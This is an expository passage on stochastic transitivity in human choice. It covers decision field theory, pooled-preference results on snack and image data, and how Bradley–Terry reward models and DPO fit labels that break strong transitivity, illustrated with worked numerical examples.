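The students also had to answer within one, two or three seconds. With the low-risk gamble, extra time raised the rate of correct choices (those with the higher average payoff) from 88.5 to 93.7 percent. With the high-risk gamble, it lowered the rate from 67.6 to 59.3 percent. Recalling more outcomes should help in both cases, so averaging can't fully explain the results. Busemeyer suggested that people start with a slight bias towards sure gains and against sure losses. When time is short, this bias often decides a difficult choice and happens to favor the correct option, but with more time the noisy outcomes outweigh it.

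### Shifting attention

Busemeyer and James Townsend developed these ideas into decision field theory. The abstract of *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) lists violations of strong transitivity among the findings that the theory explains. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) sets out a general version in which a person's attention moves between attributes and possible outcomes. At each moment, the person compares the options on whatever they are attending to and adds the result to a running preference. They choose the leading option when time runs out, or as soon as its lead reaches a threshold.

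Suppose the child with the bicycles thinks half the time about getting around and half the time about companionship. The bicycle is 10 points better than the pony for getting around and 10 points worse for companionship. The bell adds 1 point for getting around and nothing for companionship. When the child compares the two bicycles, the one with the bell is ahead by 1 point or 0 points, depending on which of the two the child is thinking about. Its average lead is 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Compared with the pony, the bicycle with the bell is ahead by 11 points or behind by 10. Its average lead is still 0.5 points, but the standard deviation is 10.5, which is 21 times as large.

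Busemeyer and Diederich point out that, with a fixed deadline, the theory is a version of Thurstone's model with correlated errors. Shifts in attention produce the correlations, so the researcher doesn't have to assume them separately. For pairs decided after the same amount of time, the choice probability depends on the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and moderate transitivity holds.

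The result can differ when people stop at a threshold. Busemeyer shows that if the process is unbiased, the choice depends on the average difference divided by the variance of that difference, multiplied by the distance between the thresholds. Variances don't have to obey the triangle inequality. Suppose three options are evenly spaced, so that at every moment a's lead over c is twice its lead over b and twice b's lead over c. The average lead of a over c is twice as large, but its variance is four times as large, so the ratio is half as large. If people use the same thresholds for every pair, they will choose a over c less reliably than a over b or b over c, and moderate transitivity fails. If they raise the thresholds in proportion to the standard deviation of the difference, moderate transitivity holds. Weak transitivity holds in both cases, because an unbiased process favours the option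 with the higher average value.

### Learning and trade-offs

Two newer models come from economics. In Paulo Natenzon's 2019 model, a person starts out knowing nothing about how two options differ in value, receives noisy information about both, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the option that now seems better. The errors in the information are more closely correlated for options that are easier to compare. For pairs, this gives the same formula as Thurstone's model with correlated errors, except that all choices become more reliable as information accumulates. Junnan He and Natenzon therefore list it as a moderate utility model. Natenzon was mainly interested in how a third option changes the choice between the other two.

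Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang focus on trade-offs instead of similarity. In their basic model, a comparison is easier when more of the total advantage belongs to one option. Each option's advantages are weighted by the importance of the attribute and added up. The difference between the two totals is then divided by their sum. This ratio is close to 0 when the advantages nearly balance, and reaches its maximum of 1 when one option dominates the other, however small the improvement. The sum is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so moderate transitivity holds.

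If F is a straight line, this is the same calculation as in elimination by aspects, with each option's advantages as its unique aspects. For the three gambles worth about 87 cents, we can assume for simplicity that people add up the chance and the prize, and that a percentage point of probability counts as much as 76 cents of prize money. The 5 percent chance of $17.50 then has an advantage of $7.80 over the 9 percent chance of $9.70, and a disadvantage worth about $3. The model predicts that people choose it 72 percent of the time, which matches the observed figure. It also predicts that people choose the 29 percent chance of $3 over the 5 percent gamble 56 percent of the time, and over the 9 percent gamble 69 percent of the time. The observed figures were 59 and 51 percent. The model's predictions therefore violate strong transitivity slightly, but much less than the choices in the experiment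 did.

### Telling the explanations apart

The models differ in which violations they allow:

| Model | What makes a pair easy to compare | Can moderate transitivity fail? | Can weak transitivity fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone with correlated errors, and Natenzon's learning model | similar errors about both options | no | no |
| Elimination by aspects | few unique aspects on the losing side | no | no |
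| Shubatt and Yang's trade-off model | advantages that point the same way | no | no |
| Contrast weighting | a small difference that people largely ignore | yes | yes |
| Decision field theory, fixed deadline | a steady difference as attention shifts | no | no |
| Decision field theory, same thresholds for every pair | the same | yes | no, without a bias |

Cycles like those in Tversky's five gambles are the clearest evidence for something like contrast weighting, because weights that change with the size of a difference can produce them, but no moderate utility model can. The large gamble study is weaker evidence, because its few violations of moderate transitivity fit contrast weighting but could also be sampling error.

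The rectangle result also fits both explanations. Errors in judging similar shapes may be shared, but a larger rectangle with the same proportions is also both taller and wider, so there is no trade-off between height and width. A better experiment would vary similarity and trade-offs independently. For example, it could include pairs of very different options where one dominates, and pairs of nearly identical options where neither does.

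Another useful experiment would take two options with a trade-off between them and halve every difference. In a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are weighted sums of the attributes, the choice moves closer to an even split. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the split stays the same because the net difference and the total difference both halve. Decision field theory with a fixed deadline also predicts no change, if shifting attention is the only source of noise. With the same thresholds for every pair instead of a deadline, the theory predicts more consistent choices, because halving the differences cuts the variance to a quarter. People would stop noticing the differences once they became small enough, and every model would need some extra noise to allow for that.

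Experimenters can also change the correlation between two gambles' outcomes without changing either gamble's prizes or probabilities. If both gambles pay out on the same draw, one may pay more whatever is drawn, whereas with separate draws either could pay more. Decision field theory predicts that changing the correlation will affect how consistently people choose. Contrast weighting predicts no effect, since it depends only on the prizes and their probabilities. Busemeyer reports that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak showed in 1963 that a known correlation between the outcomes does influence choices.

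Finally, decision field theory predicts how long people take as well as what they choose. In Busemeyer's second experiment, six other students could draw as many sample outcomes of an unfamiliar lottery as they liked before choosing between it and a certain amount. For all six, the number they drew depended on the lottery's average or its variability, which they didn't know beforehand, so they can't have decided in advance how many to draw. When samples were free, they generally drew the most when the lottery and the certain amount were close in value, which suggests that they stopped once the evidence was strong enough. To explain this, the other models in the table would need an additional account of when people stop sampling.

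## Could the violations come from pooling people with different tastes?

The models in the previous section describe how one person compares two options, but most of the percentages they explain are averages over many people. If people choose a over b 60 percent of the time, each of them may choose a with probability 0.6, or 60 percent of them may always choose a while the rest always choose b. In the second case, nobody finds the choice difficult. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that differences in taste alone can make pooled data violate strong transitivity, and argues that researchers can mistake these differences for difficult comparisons.

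### Three snacks and four rankings

Si's main example comes from an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018. In it, 31 people each saw every pair of 17 snacks once and chose the snack they would rather eat at the end of the experiment. KitKat beat M&M's by 26 to 5 (84 percent), M&M's beat fruit snacks by 18 to 13 (58 percent), and KitKat beat fruit snacks by only 19 to 12 (61 percent). Given the first two results, strong transitivity requires KitKat to beat fruit snacks at least 84 percent of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 88 percent.

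One could say that KitKat and M&M's are easy to compare because both are chocolate. But 31 people with fixed rankings would produce exactly the same results if they were divided like this:

| Ranking, from best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 18 |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 1 |

Each of these people always chooses the snack they rank higher, so everyone obeys strong transitivity. The pooled figures violate it because of the seven people in the second row, who choose KitKat over M&M's but not over fruit snacks.

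Savage's story also works for a group of children with different tastes. Suppose half of them want a bicycle, half want a pony, and all of them prefer a bicycle with a bell to one without. Then the group always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and chooses each bicycle over the pony half the time, even though every child has a definite preference.

The four rankings are only one way to produce the snack figures, but another task in Clithero's experiment gives more direct evidence that tastes differed. The same people said whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, ten times per snack. Of the 31 people, 26 never changed their answer for either fruit snacks or M&M's. Nine of them always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six had the opposite order. The other 11 put both snacks above the bar or both below it. Using these data, Si rejects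 the hypothesis that everyone's preferences run in the same direction (p < 0.001). Most people also seemed to know what they liked, though some may have remembered their earlier answers.

### What a mix of people can produce

Si asks whether pooled choice probabilities could be a weighted average of the probabilities of people who each satisfy simple scalability, with any number of types of people in any proportions. With three options, the probabilities for the three pairs are the coordinates of a point in a cube. People who obey strong transitivity and share a ranking lie in one flat-sided region of the cube, and the six possible rankings give six regions. Averaging points from different regions fills in the space between them, giving the smallest convex shape that contains all six.

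Si's theorem describes this shape by its corners, where every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. Pooled probabilities can come from a mix of people exactly when they are a weighted average of these corners, which a computer can check. For three options, the theorem reduces to a simple condition:

0 ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

If someone has a fixed ranking, each probability is 0 or 1. If they prefer a to b and b to c, they also prefer a to c, and the expression equals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the first two preferences holds, the expression is 1 minus either 0 or 1. If neither holds, the ranking is c, b, a, and the expression is 0. The expression is therefore 0 or 1 for each person, so its average across people lies between 0 and 1. Allowing people to choose with some randomness doesn't widen this range, because the expression is also between 0 and 1 at the corners where some probabilities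 are 1/2.

The snack figures give 0.84 + 0.58 − 0.61 = 0.81, which is below the limit of 1, so they pass. Suppose instead that people choose a over b with probability 0.9, b over c with probability 0.9, and a over c with probability 0.6. The total is then 1.2, so no mix of tastes can produce these figures. Only 10 percent of choices favor b over a, and only 10 percent favor c over b. If each person has a fixed ranking, at least 80 percent of people must rank a above b and b above c, so a must be chosen over c at least 80 percent of the time. A single person could still produce these figures if a and c were hard enough to compare.

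Si also gives an example that requires both explanations, with P(a,b) = 0.65, P(b,c) = 0.65 and P(a,c) = 0.1. The expression is again 1.2, so a mix of tastes alone can't explain it. The preferences also form a cycle, so neither can a single person with consistent values who finds some comparisons hard. But two people can produce these probabilities if one ranks the options c, a, b and the other ranks them b, c, a. Each chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 0.9 when the two options are next to each other in their ranking, but only 0.6 when choosing between their best and worst options.

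The condition for three options is that P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) lies between 0 and 1. This is the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used for one person whose ranking changes over time, applied in both directions. Any triple that obeys moderate transitivity satisfies it. If P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), the expression is at most the larger of the two, which can't exceed 1. The expression also can't be negative, because P(a,b) and P(b,c) add up to at least 1 and P(a,c) is at most 1. The moderate utility model therefore always passes this test for differences in taste.

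Si proves more generally that, with up to five options, a population of people who each follow the moderate utility model can produce exactly the same pooled probabilities as one whose members each follow simple scalability. So if pooled data on five or fewer options pass, the explanation may be differences in taste, but it may equally be that people find some pairs harder to compare than others.

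The same problem affects attempts to measure similarity from choices. He and Natenzon show that a violation of strong transitivity reveals which of two pairs is more similar, but this assumes that the probabilities describe one person. Their rule, applied to the pooled snack figures, would imply that KitKat is more similar to M&M's than to fruit snacks, even if the figures actually came from the four fixed rankings. Si works out when pooled data can identify the hardest comparison, assuming that everyone agrees on which one it is. The figures 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 identify a and c as the hardest pair, but the snack figures are compatible with any of the three pairs being the hardest.

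### Results for snacks and images

Si applied the method to all the snacks and to a second data set, from a 2018 study of image similarity by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues. They took 40 images and made 15 distorted versions of each, for example by blurring or rotating it. Participants saw two versions and said which was more like the original, giving 40 responses to each of 4,800 pairs. Prashnani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, with a single score for each version.

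The table shows how often the pooled frequencies broke each condition, as a percentage of all groups of three, four or five options:

| Data and group size | Strong transitivity | Moderate transitivity | Weak transitivity | Mix of tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, 3 | 41.8 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Snacks, 4 | 85.6 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Snacks, 5 | 99.0 | 57.7 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Images, 3 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
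| Images, 4 | 70.0 | 11.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Images, 5 | 92.6 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 0.7 |

A mix of tastes fits almost all the real data, so Si checks whether it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. If one picks the probabilities for three options at random, a mix of tastes can account for them 67 percent of the time, while weak transitivity holds 75 percent of the time. With five options, the figures are 4.8 and 11.7 percent. Weak transitivity is all that the weak utility model, the most permissive form of the hard-comparison explanation, requires. Differences in taste rule out more random data than this model does and also fit the real data better, so Si concludes that they are the better explanation.

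### Sampling error in the counts

This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because chance affects the two conditions very differently. For example, M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 to 13. This cycle violates weak transitivity, and Si shows that groups with different rankings could produce it. But if the three snacks were tied and all 31 people chose at random, a cycle would appear in a quarter of experiments, while the results would break the condition for a mix of tastes in only about 0.1 percent. Ties are common among 17 snacks, so the 4 percent of triples that break weak transitivity may all be noise. Regenwetter and colleagues likewise warn that when choices are close to evenly split, tests of weak transitivity in small samples can produce false positives very often.

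Random probabilities are also a poor benchmark for pooled data. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, point out that the triangle inequality always holds when every probability is between 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging over people who disagree pushes probabilities towards 1/2, so pooled data are more likely to satisfy the inequality than randomly chosen probabilities are.

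The 99 percent in the table is also less dramatic than it seems, because every group of five snacks contains ten triples. If each triple failed independently 41.8 percent of the time, 99.6 percent of the groups would contain at least one failure. The KitKat example isn't strong evidence by itself either. It rests on a gap of seven people, between 26 and 19. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance roughly 2 percent of the time, and there were 680 triples to choose from.

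The size of the violations matters as well as their number. Regenwetter and colleagues compare the problem to flipping ten coins 20 times each. Few will land heads exactly ten times, but if they all come close, there is no reason to think any is biased. One coin that lands heads all 20 times would be strong evidence of bias, whatever the others did. Among Tversky's eight participants, one broke six of the 20 triangle inequalities with a p-value of 0.34, while another broke only one but had a lower p-value, 0.20.

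Si provides a proper statistical test, which measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest ones that a mix of tastes could produce. For the images, Si looked for violations in one half of the data and tested only those groups in the other half. The test rejected a mix of tastes for one triple, 13 groups of four and 66 groups of five. These are tiny fractions of the total, but each half had only about 20 responses per pair. By a rough calculation, a test with so few responses would reject a mix of tastes only about 40 percent of the time if the true probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

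### Larger collections of pooled data

Most other pooled data also fit a mix of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across people, many from experiments designed to produce cycles. Only 12 fell outside what such a mix allows, and four did so significantly, about as many as one would expect from false positives.

McCausland and colleagues designed an experiment for pooled choices. They asked 1,042 Canadians one question on each of 32 topics, such as pizzas, paintings and flight itineraries. Each topic had five options, and about 40 people saw each pair. Because each person answered only one question per topic, answers to different questions on the same topic were independent, which simplifies the statistical analysis. The triangle inequality was very likely to hold for almost every topic. Only six topics gave strong evidence about strong transitivity,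 some for it and others against it. The clearest evidence against it came from choices about how to divide $100 among charities.

The best-known violations also satisfy Si's condition. The expression is 0.85 + 0.50 − 0.67 = 0.68 for the rectangles, 0.80 for the three gambles worth about 87 cents, 0.67 and 0.79 for the two triples of lotteries at Caltech, and 0.78 for the frog calls. All except the 87-cent gambles obey moderate transitivity, which guarantees that they satisfy the condition. Because all these figures are pooled, they cannot show whether individuals find some comparisons harder or disagree with one another.

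### Evidence from individuals

The most direct way to rule out pooling is to find violations in one person's choices. Mellers and colleagues collected individual ratings, and a typical participant's ratings broke strong transitivity in about half of the triples. Differences between people can't explain this, because all three ratings in a triple came from the same person. But careless ratings could account for many of these violations.

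Repeated choices by the same person are better evidence. In Busemeyer's experiment with low-risk and high-risk gambles, each of the six students showed a pattern of choices that no single score per gamble can fit. The sample was small, and the experiment tested the effect of the gambles' variability, not their similarity. Still, it shows that strong transitivity can fail without pooling across people.

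But even one person's choices can be a mix of different tastes. A child who wants a bicycle on some days and a pony on others produces the same percentages over time as a group of children with fixed tastes. The two explanations therefore begin to overlap. In Thurstone's model with correlated errors, every option has a definite perceived value on each occasion, so the person has a definite ranking each time. The percentages come from averaging over occasions, which is mathematically the same as averaging over people. Only people whose choices violate the triangle inequalities need a different explanation, and experiments with gambles like Tversky's have found some.

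### Options tuned to each person

Another approach is to remove differences in taste beforehand, as Soltani and colleagues did by adjusting their low-risk and high-risk gambles to each student's taste. If a student is exactly indifferent between two gambles, simple scalability requires the student to choose each of them equally often over any third gamble. If every student is indifferent, the same must hold for the pooled choices. Yet students chose a better version of the low-risk gamble over the original 95 percent of the time and over the high-risk gamble only 78 percent of the time.

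The adjustment wasn't perfect, so some differences in taste remained, but they would have to be enormous to explain the results under Bradley–Terry. Suppose half the students preferred the high-risk gamble, the other half preferred the low-risk one equally strongly, and all of them chose the better version over the low-risk gamble 95 percent of the time. The pooled rate of choosing the better version over the high-risk gamble would fall to 78 percent only if each student chose their favourite of the two matched gambles about 94 percent of the time. The results for the worse version would require about 98 percent. Preferences that strong would mean the adjustment had failed almost completely.

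Other forms of simple scalability are harder to rule out, because they don't fix the exact relation between the three probabilities. Under such a model, a student who leaned only slightly towards the high-risk gamble could choose the better version over the low-risk gamble 95 percent of the time but over the high-risk gamble only slightly more than half the time. So the tuned gambles are good evidence that Bradley–Terry fails for individuals, but weaker evidence that every model with one score per option does.

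### Tasks with a right answer

Taste doesn't affect which of two rectangles is larger, but people may perceive the rectangles differently. Rectangle a was larger than b and c by the same amount, and only c had a different shape. Suppose half the inmates overestimated rectangles shaped like c and the other half underestimated them. If everyone otherwise followed Thurstone's model with the same independent noise in every comparison, a bias of about 1.4 times the true difference in area would reproduce all three percentages. This bias would be small relative to the size of the rectangles, since a was only slightly larger than the others.

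The two explanations make different predictions about b and c, which have equal areas. If different shapes are simply harder to compare, each inmate should split about evenly between b and c. If the inmates have opposite biases, about half of them should choose b 92 percent of the time, and the other half should choose c 92 percent of the time. The pooled rate is 50 percent either way, so only repeated judgments by individual inmates can distinguish the two explanations. The rectangle experiment therefore rules out differences in taste, but it doesn't rule out other differences between people, such as these biases.

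Differences in knowledge raise the same problem. McCausland and colleagues' experiment included questions about which city is furthest north. For these questions, their analysis favoured moderate transitivity but counted against strong transitivity. Of the 40 people who compared London with Paris, 32 correctly chose London, and 36 of 40 correctly chose Vancouver over Seattle. Most people can picture these neighbouring cities on a map, but comparing London with Vancouver is probably harder. Each person may be unsure about cities on different continents, or some may firmly believe that European cities are further north and others the opposite.

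### Annotators who disagree

Reward models are trained on comparisons pooled from many annotators. Suppose the annotators compare a short answer, the same answer with a typo corrected, and a long, detailed answer. Nearly all of them prefer the corrected short answer to the original, but they split about evenly when either short answer is paired with the long one. This is Savage's pattern again, and the pooled percentages don't show whether each annotator is undecided between short and long answers or whether half prefer short answers and half prefer long ones.

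If each annotator is torn between the short and long answers, roughly equal rewards describe all of their views fairly well. The model then needs a way to make choices noisier for some pairs than for others. Clearer instructions or more time might help the annotators decide, but knowing who gave each label would add little. If the annotators instead have opposite tastes, equal rewards describe none of their views. Clearer instructions or more time would not make them agree, and a model that allows for difficult pairs would treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Developers would need separate rewards for different people or groups, or would have to decide whose preferences count.

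To find out which it is, developers could show an annotator the same pair again after enough other comparisons that they are unlikely to remember it. Someone with a settled preference will usually repeat their choice, and someone who is torn will often switch. A new annotator's label can't substitute for the repeat, because their tastes may differ. Pooled labels could in principle separate simple scalability from the moderate utility model, but only with at least six answers to the same prompt, because Si showed that the two models are indistinguishable with five or fewer.

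## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model learn from preferences that break the rule?

Developers train reward models on pooled labels, whether individual annotators are unsure or different annotators disagree. A Bradley–Terry model has to summarise those labels with one score per answer. If the labels violate strong transitivity, no set of scores fits them exactly, so training produces a compromise. This compromise can be calculated exactly for three answers. The resulting scores can rank an answer first even though most people prefer another answer to it.

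### Current use

Bradley–Terry is still the usual way to train reward models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* calls it the predominant approach, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) adopts its loss as standard practice. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes it in the standard recipe, in which the reward is a language model's output at the last token of the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training an assistant, uses a Bradley–Terry reward model in its final stage to reward open-ended quality, which no automatic test can check. Earlier stages, such as those for mathematics and coding, check answers directly.

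Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model but makes the same assumption. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, DPO puts

β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here π is the probability that the language model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant. The comparisons then train the language model directly, and a gap in score becomes a shift in how likely one answer is relative to another.

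*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, lists 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs for DPO, depending on the model. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online version of DPO, in which the model in training produces two answers and a second model picks the better one. The second model processes both answers together, so its judgment of one answer could depend on the other. But DPO still has to fit those choices with one score per answer.

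### An error that seems to matter too little

Suppose people compare three answers to one prompt. A contains an error, A′ is the same answer with the error fixed, and B takes a different approach. Each pair is compared equally often, and enough times that we can ignore sampling error. People choose A′ over A 95 percent of the time, split evenly between A and B, and choose A′ over B 55 percent of the time. As in the bicycle example, these preferences violate strong transitivity, which would require people to choose A′ over B at least 95 percent of the time.

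The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.82 for A′, 0 for B and −0.60 for A. (Only the differences matter, so B can be set to 0.) They give these predictions:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A′ over A | 95% | 81% |
| A′ over B | 55% | 69% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model gets the order right, but it understates the one clear preference and predicts a clear preference for B over A where people have none. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* explains that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss also minimises the average mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The model therefore spreads the error across all three pairs, and each prediction is off by about 14 points.

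### A winner that ranks second

Suppose people like B slightly more, choosing it over A′ 55 percent of the time and over A 56 percent of the time, and still choose A′ over A 95 percent of the time. B wins both of its pairs, so the majority order is B, A′, A. Moderate transitivity holds because 56 percent is more than 55. Strong transitivity again fails because it requires B to beat A at least 95 percent of the time.

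The best-fitting scores are now about 0.43 for A′, 0 for B and −0.92 for A. The model ranks A′ first and predicts that people choose it over B 61 percent of the time, although most people choose B. With the other two percentages unchanged, the model would rank B first only if B beat A′ more than 69.5 percent of the time.

### Why total wins decide the order

The reason lies in how the loss behaves at its minimum, where a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. If people compare all pairs equally often, setting the derivative with respect to the score of answer i to zero gives

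Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ P(i,j),

where both sums run over all the other answers j. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for answer i if it meets every other answer once. The right side is the number it actually gets. In the second example, the totals are:

- A′: 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40
- B: 0.55 + 0.56 = 1.11
- A: 0.05 + 0.44 = 0.49

In the model, an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins. Predicted and actual win totals are equal, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for any choice probabilities, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They call an answer's average win rate its Borda count, after a voting rule. The result holds whether the probabilities come from hard comparisons or from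 annotators with different tastes.

Matching the totals also explains why the three errors in the first example are the same size. The model gives A′ 14 points too few against A, so it has to give A′ 14 points too many against B.

Under strong transitivity, the answer that wins a direct comparison also does at least as well as the other against every rival. It therefore has more total wins, so the fitted order agrees with the majority. Moderate transitivity does not guarantee this. In the second example, A′ loses narrowly to B but beats A 95% of the time, while B beats A only 56% of the time. This gives A′ more total wins, so the model ranks it above B even though the majority prefers B.

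The scores depend only on these totals. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove a result that goes back to Harry Joe in 1988, that Bradley–Terry can match essentially any possible set of total wins. Quite different preferences can therefore lead to identical scores. Suppose another group chooses A′ over A only 55 percent of the time, A′ over B 95 percent of the time and B over A 90 percent of the time. This group hardly cares about the error and has strong views on the approach, the reverse of the people in the first example. Yet the totals are the same (1.50 for A′, 0.95 for B and 0.55 for A), so the reward model would be the same.

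### The scores depend on which pairs people compare

When scores can't describe the preferences exactly, the choice of which pairs people compare affects the scores the model learns. If scores could describe them exactly, the choice of pairs would matter little, as long as the comparisons linked all the answers and there were enough of them. The table shows the results for the second example when people never compare one of the three pairs. B has a score of 0 throughout.

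| Pairs that people compare | Score of A′ | Score of A | Predicted chance that B beats A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three, equally often | 0.43 | −0.92 | 39% |
| A′ with B, A with B | −0.20 | −0.24 | 55% |
| A′ with B, A′ with A | −0.20 | −3.15 | 55% |
| A′ with A, A with B | 2.70 | −0.24 | 6% |

People actually choose B over A′ 55 percent of the time in every row. When the model is trained on only two of the three pairs, it always fits both exactly, so all of its prediction error falls on the pair left out. In the second row, it predicts that A′, which fixes the mistake in A, beats A only 51 percent of the time. In the last row, it predicts that people almost always choose A′ over B.

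In practice, developers often draw both answers from a language model, so common answers appear in more comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where both answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. Its condition for the DPO optimum implies that the scores rank answers by their average win rate against the sampled answers. In the second example, whether A′ or B ranks first therefore depends on how common the flawed answer A is, even though hardly anyone would choose A over its corrected version, A′. A′ ranks first if A makes up more than about 11 percent of the sampled answers, and B ranks first if A makes up less.

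Chen and colleagues also prove that the sampling distribution can change the ranking in identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that ranks answers by the same average. With three or more answers, there are transitive preferences for which the best answer can be ranked in any position except last, depending on the sampling distribution. For some other transitive preferences, no sampling distribution gives the correct order. If the preferences are strongly transitive, every sampling distribution gives the correct order.

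That last guarantee requires independent draws. Suppose the majority order is a, b, c, d, with P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.55, P(a,c) = P(c,d) = 0.6 and P(a,d) = P(b,d) = 0.9. These preferences satisfy strong transitivity. But if people only compare a with c, c with d, and b with d, the model's reward for a is 0.81 higher than for d, while its reward for b is 2.20 higher than for d, so it ranks b above a. Strong transitivity guarantees that the model recovers the majority order when comparisons are balanced or independently drawn, but not when they follow an arbitrary pattern.

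Experiments also show the effect of uneven sampling. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) trained outcome-predicting language models on pairs drawn mostly from their own predictions. The fitted order differed from the order of average wins in 107 of 153 conditions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers in which DPO reverses part of the preference order and lowers the average reward. This didn't happen when each pair had ten comparisons. But the language model in that example had only one adjustable parameter, and this inflexibility may have caused the failure.

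### Picking an answer and training on the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. In the first example, this method correctly picks A′ whenever it is available. If only A and B are available, it always picks B, which doesn't harm the average user but means that nobody gets A's approach. In the second example, it picks A′ over B even when A is not a candidate, although 55 percent of people prefer B to A′.

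That choice makes sense for someone who wants to beat a randomly chosen alternative, since A′ wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average and B only 55.5 percent. But half of each average comes from comparisons with A, which are irrelevant to someone choosing between A′ and B.

Reinforcement learning uses more than the order. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the best solution is then

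π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β),

where β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives A′, B and A equally often. With β = 1, the scores in the second example make A′ about 1.5 times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, they make it 73 times as likely, and the trained model gives A′ almost 99 percent of the time. If the gap between A′ and B matched people's direct choices, B would be about seven times as likely as A′ instead.

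Wrong gaps between scores can distort the trained model even when the order is right. In the first example, people are evenly split between A and B, so training should not change their relative frequency. But with β = 0.1, the false gap of 0.60 makes B almost 400 times as likely as A. DPO has the same problem because its scores are shifts in log probability.

Some training methods rescale rewards, which can magnify small errors. GRPO, a popular method, generates a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and normally divides by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* points out that the division removes information about the size of the gap. If one answer out of 16 scores higher than the rest, it gets a value of 3.75 whether it is ahead by 1.0 or by 0.1. In the first example, training would therefore reinforce one B among fifteen copies of A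 exactly as much as one A′ among fifteen copies of A, although people see no difference in value in the first case and a clear one in the second. *Rufus-Air* left out the division in a stage where an AI judge gave noisy rewards, and in a paired test this gave better results at every matched evaluation.

Repeated training can correct an error in the ranking. Suppose developers start from the second example with β = 0.1, and in each round collect new comparisons from the latest model and make that model the new reference. After the first round, the model almost never gives A, so people mostly compare A′ with B. B's probability relative to A′ then grows about sevenfold per round, and B overtakes A′ in the fourth. Eventually the model gives B almost every time, although only 55 percent of people prefer it to A′. Chen and colleagues prove that the model also collapses onto the top answer under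 strong transitivity when the reference is fully replaced each round.

Chen and colleagues tested these repeated updates with preferences built from human ratings of four answers per prompt. For each pair of answers, they picked one rated quality at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and turned the difference between the two answers' ratings on it into a choice probability. Of 7,497 sets of preferences, 4,924 satisfied strong transitivity and 118 contained cycles. They excluded the remaining third, which broke strong transitivity without forming a cycle, as in the second example.

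### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities as long as it ranks answers correctly, which they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would then be good enough, just as a classifier can be overconfident and still pick the right label. This is a good defence of Bradley–Terry in the first example if developers use the scores only to pick the best answer.

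The defence doesn't cover the second example, where the order itself is wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has a true value and that annotators are more often right when the gap in value is larger. If accuracy depends only on this gap for every pair, choices follow a score-difference model and strong transitivity holds. The defence therefore assumes that no pair is unusually easy or hard to compare for its gap in value.

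The Bradley–Terry loss does not produce the most order-consistent ranking in the second example. The order B, A′, A agrees with 68.7 percent of the labels, while the fitted order A′, B, A agrees with 65.3 percent. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison without seeing the other answer. But this classifier estimates each answer's average chance of winning, so with balanced comparisons it would also rank A′ first.

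The defence also doesn't extend to training with a drift penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and stretching some score gaps more than others changes the relative probabilities of the answers. Strong transitivity doesn't guarantee that the gaps are right either, as the earlier example with four options showed. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that whenever there are four or more options, some strongly transitive preferences are far from every score-difference model. Its example is people who choose a car by fuel economy if the difference in fuel economy is large, and by comfort otherwise.

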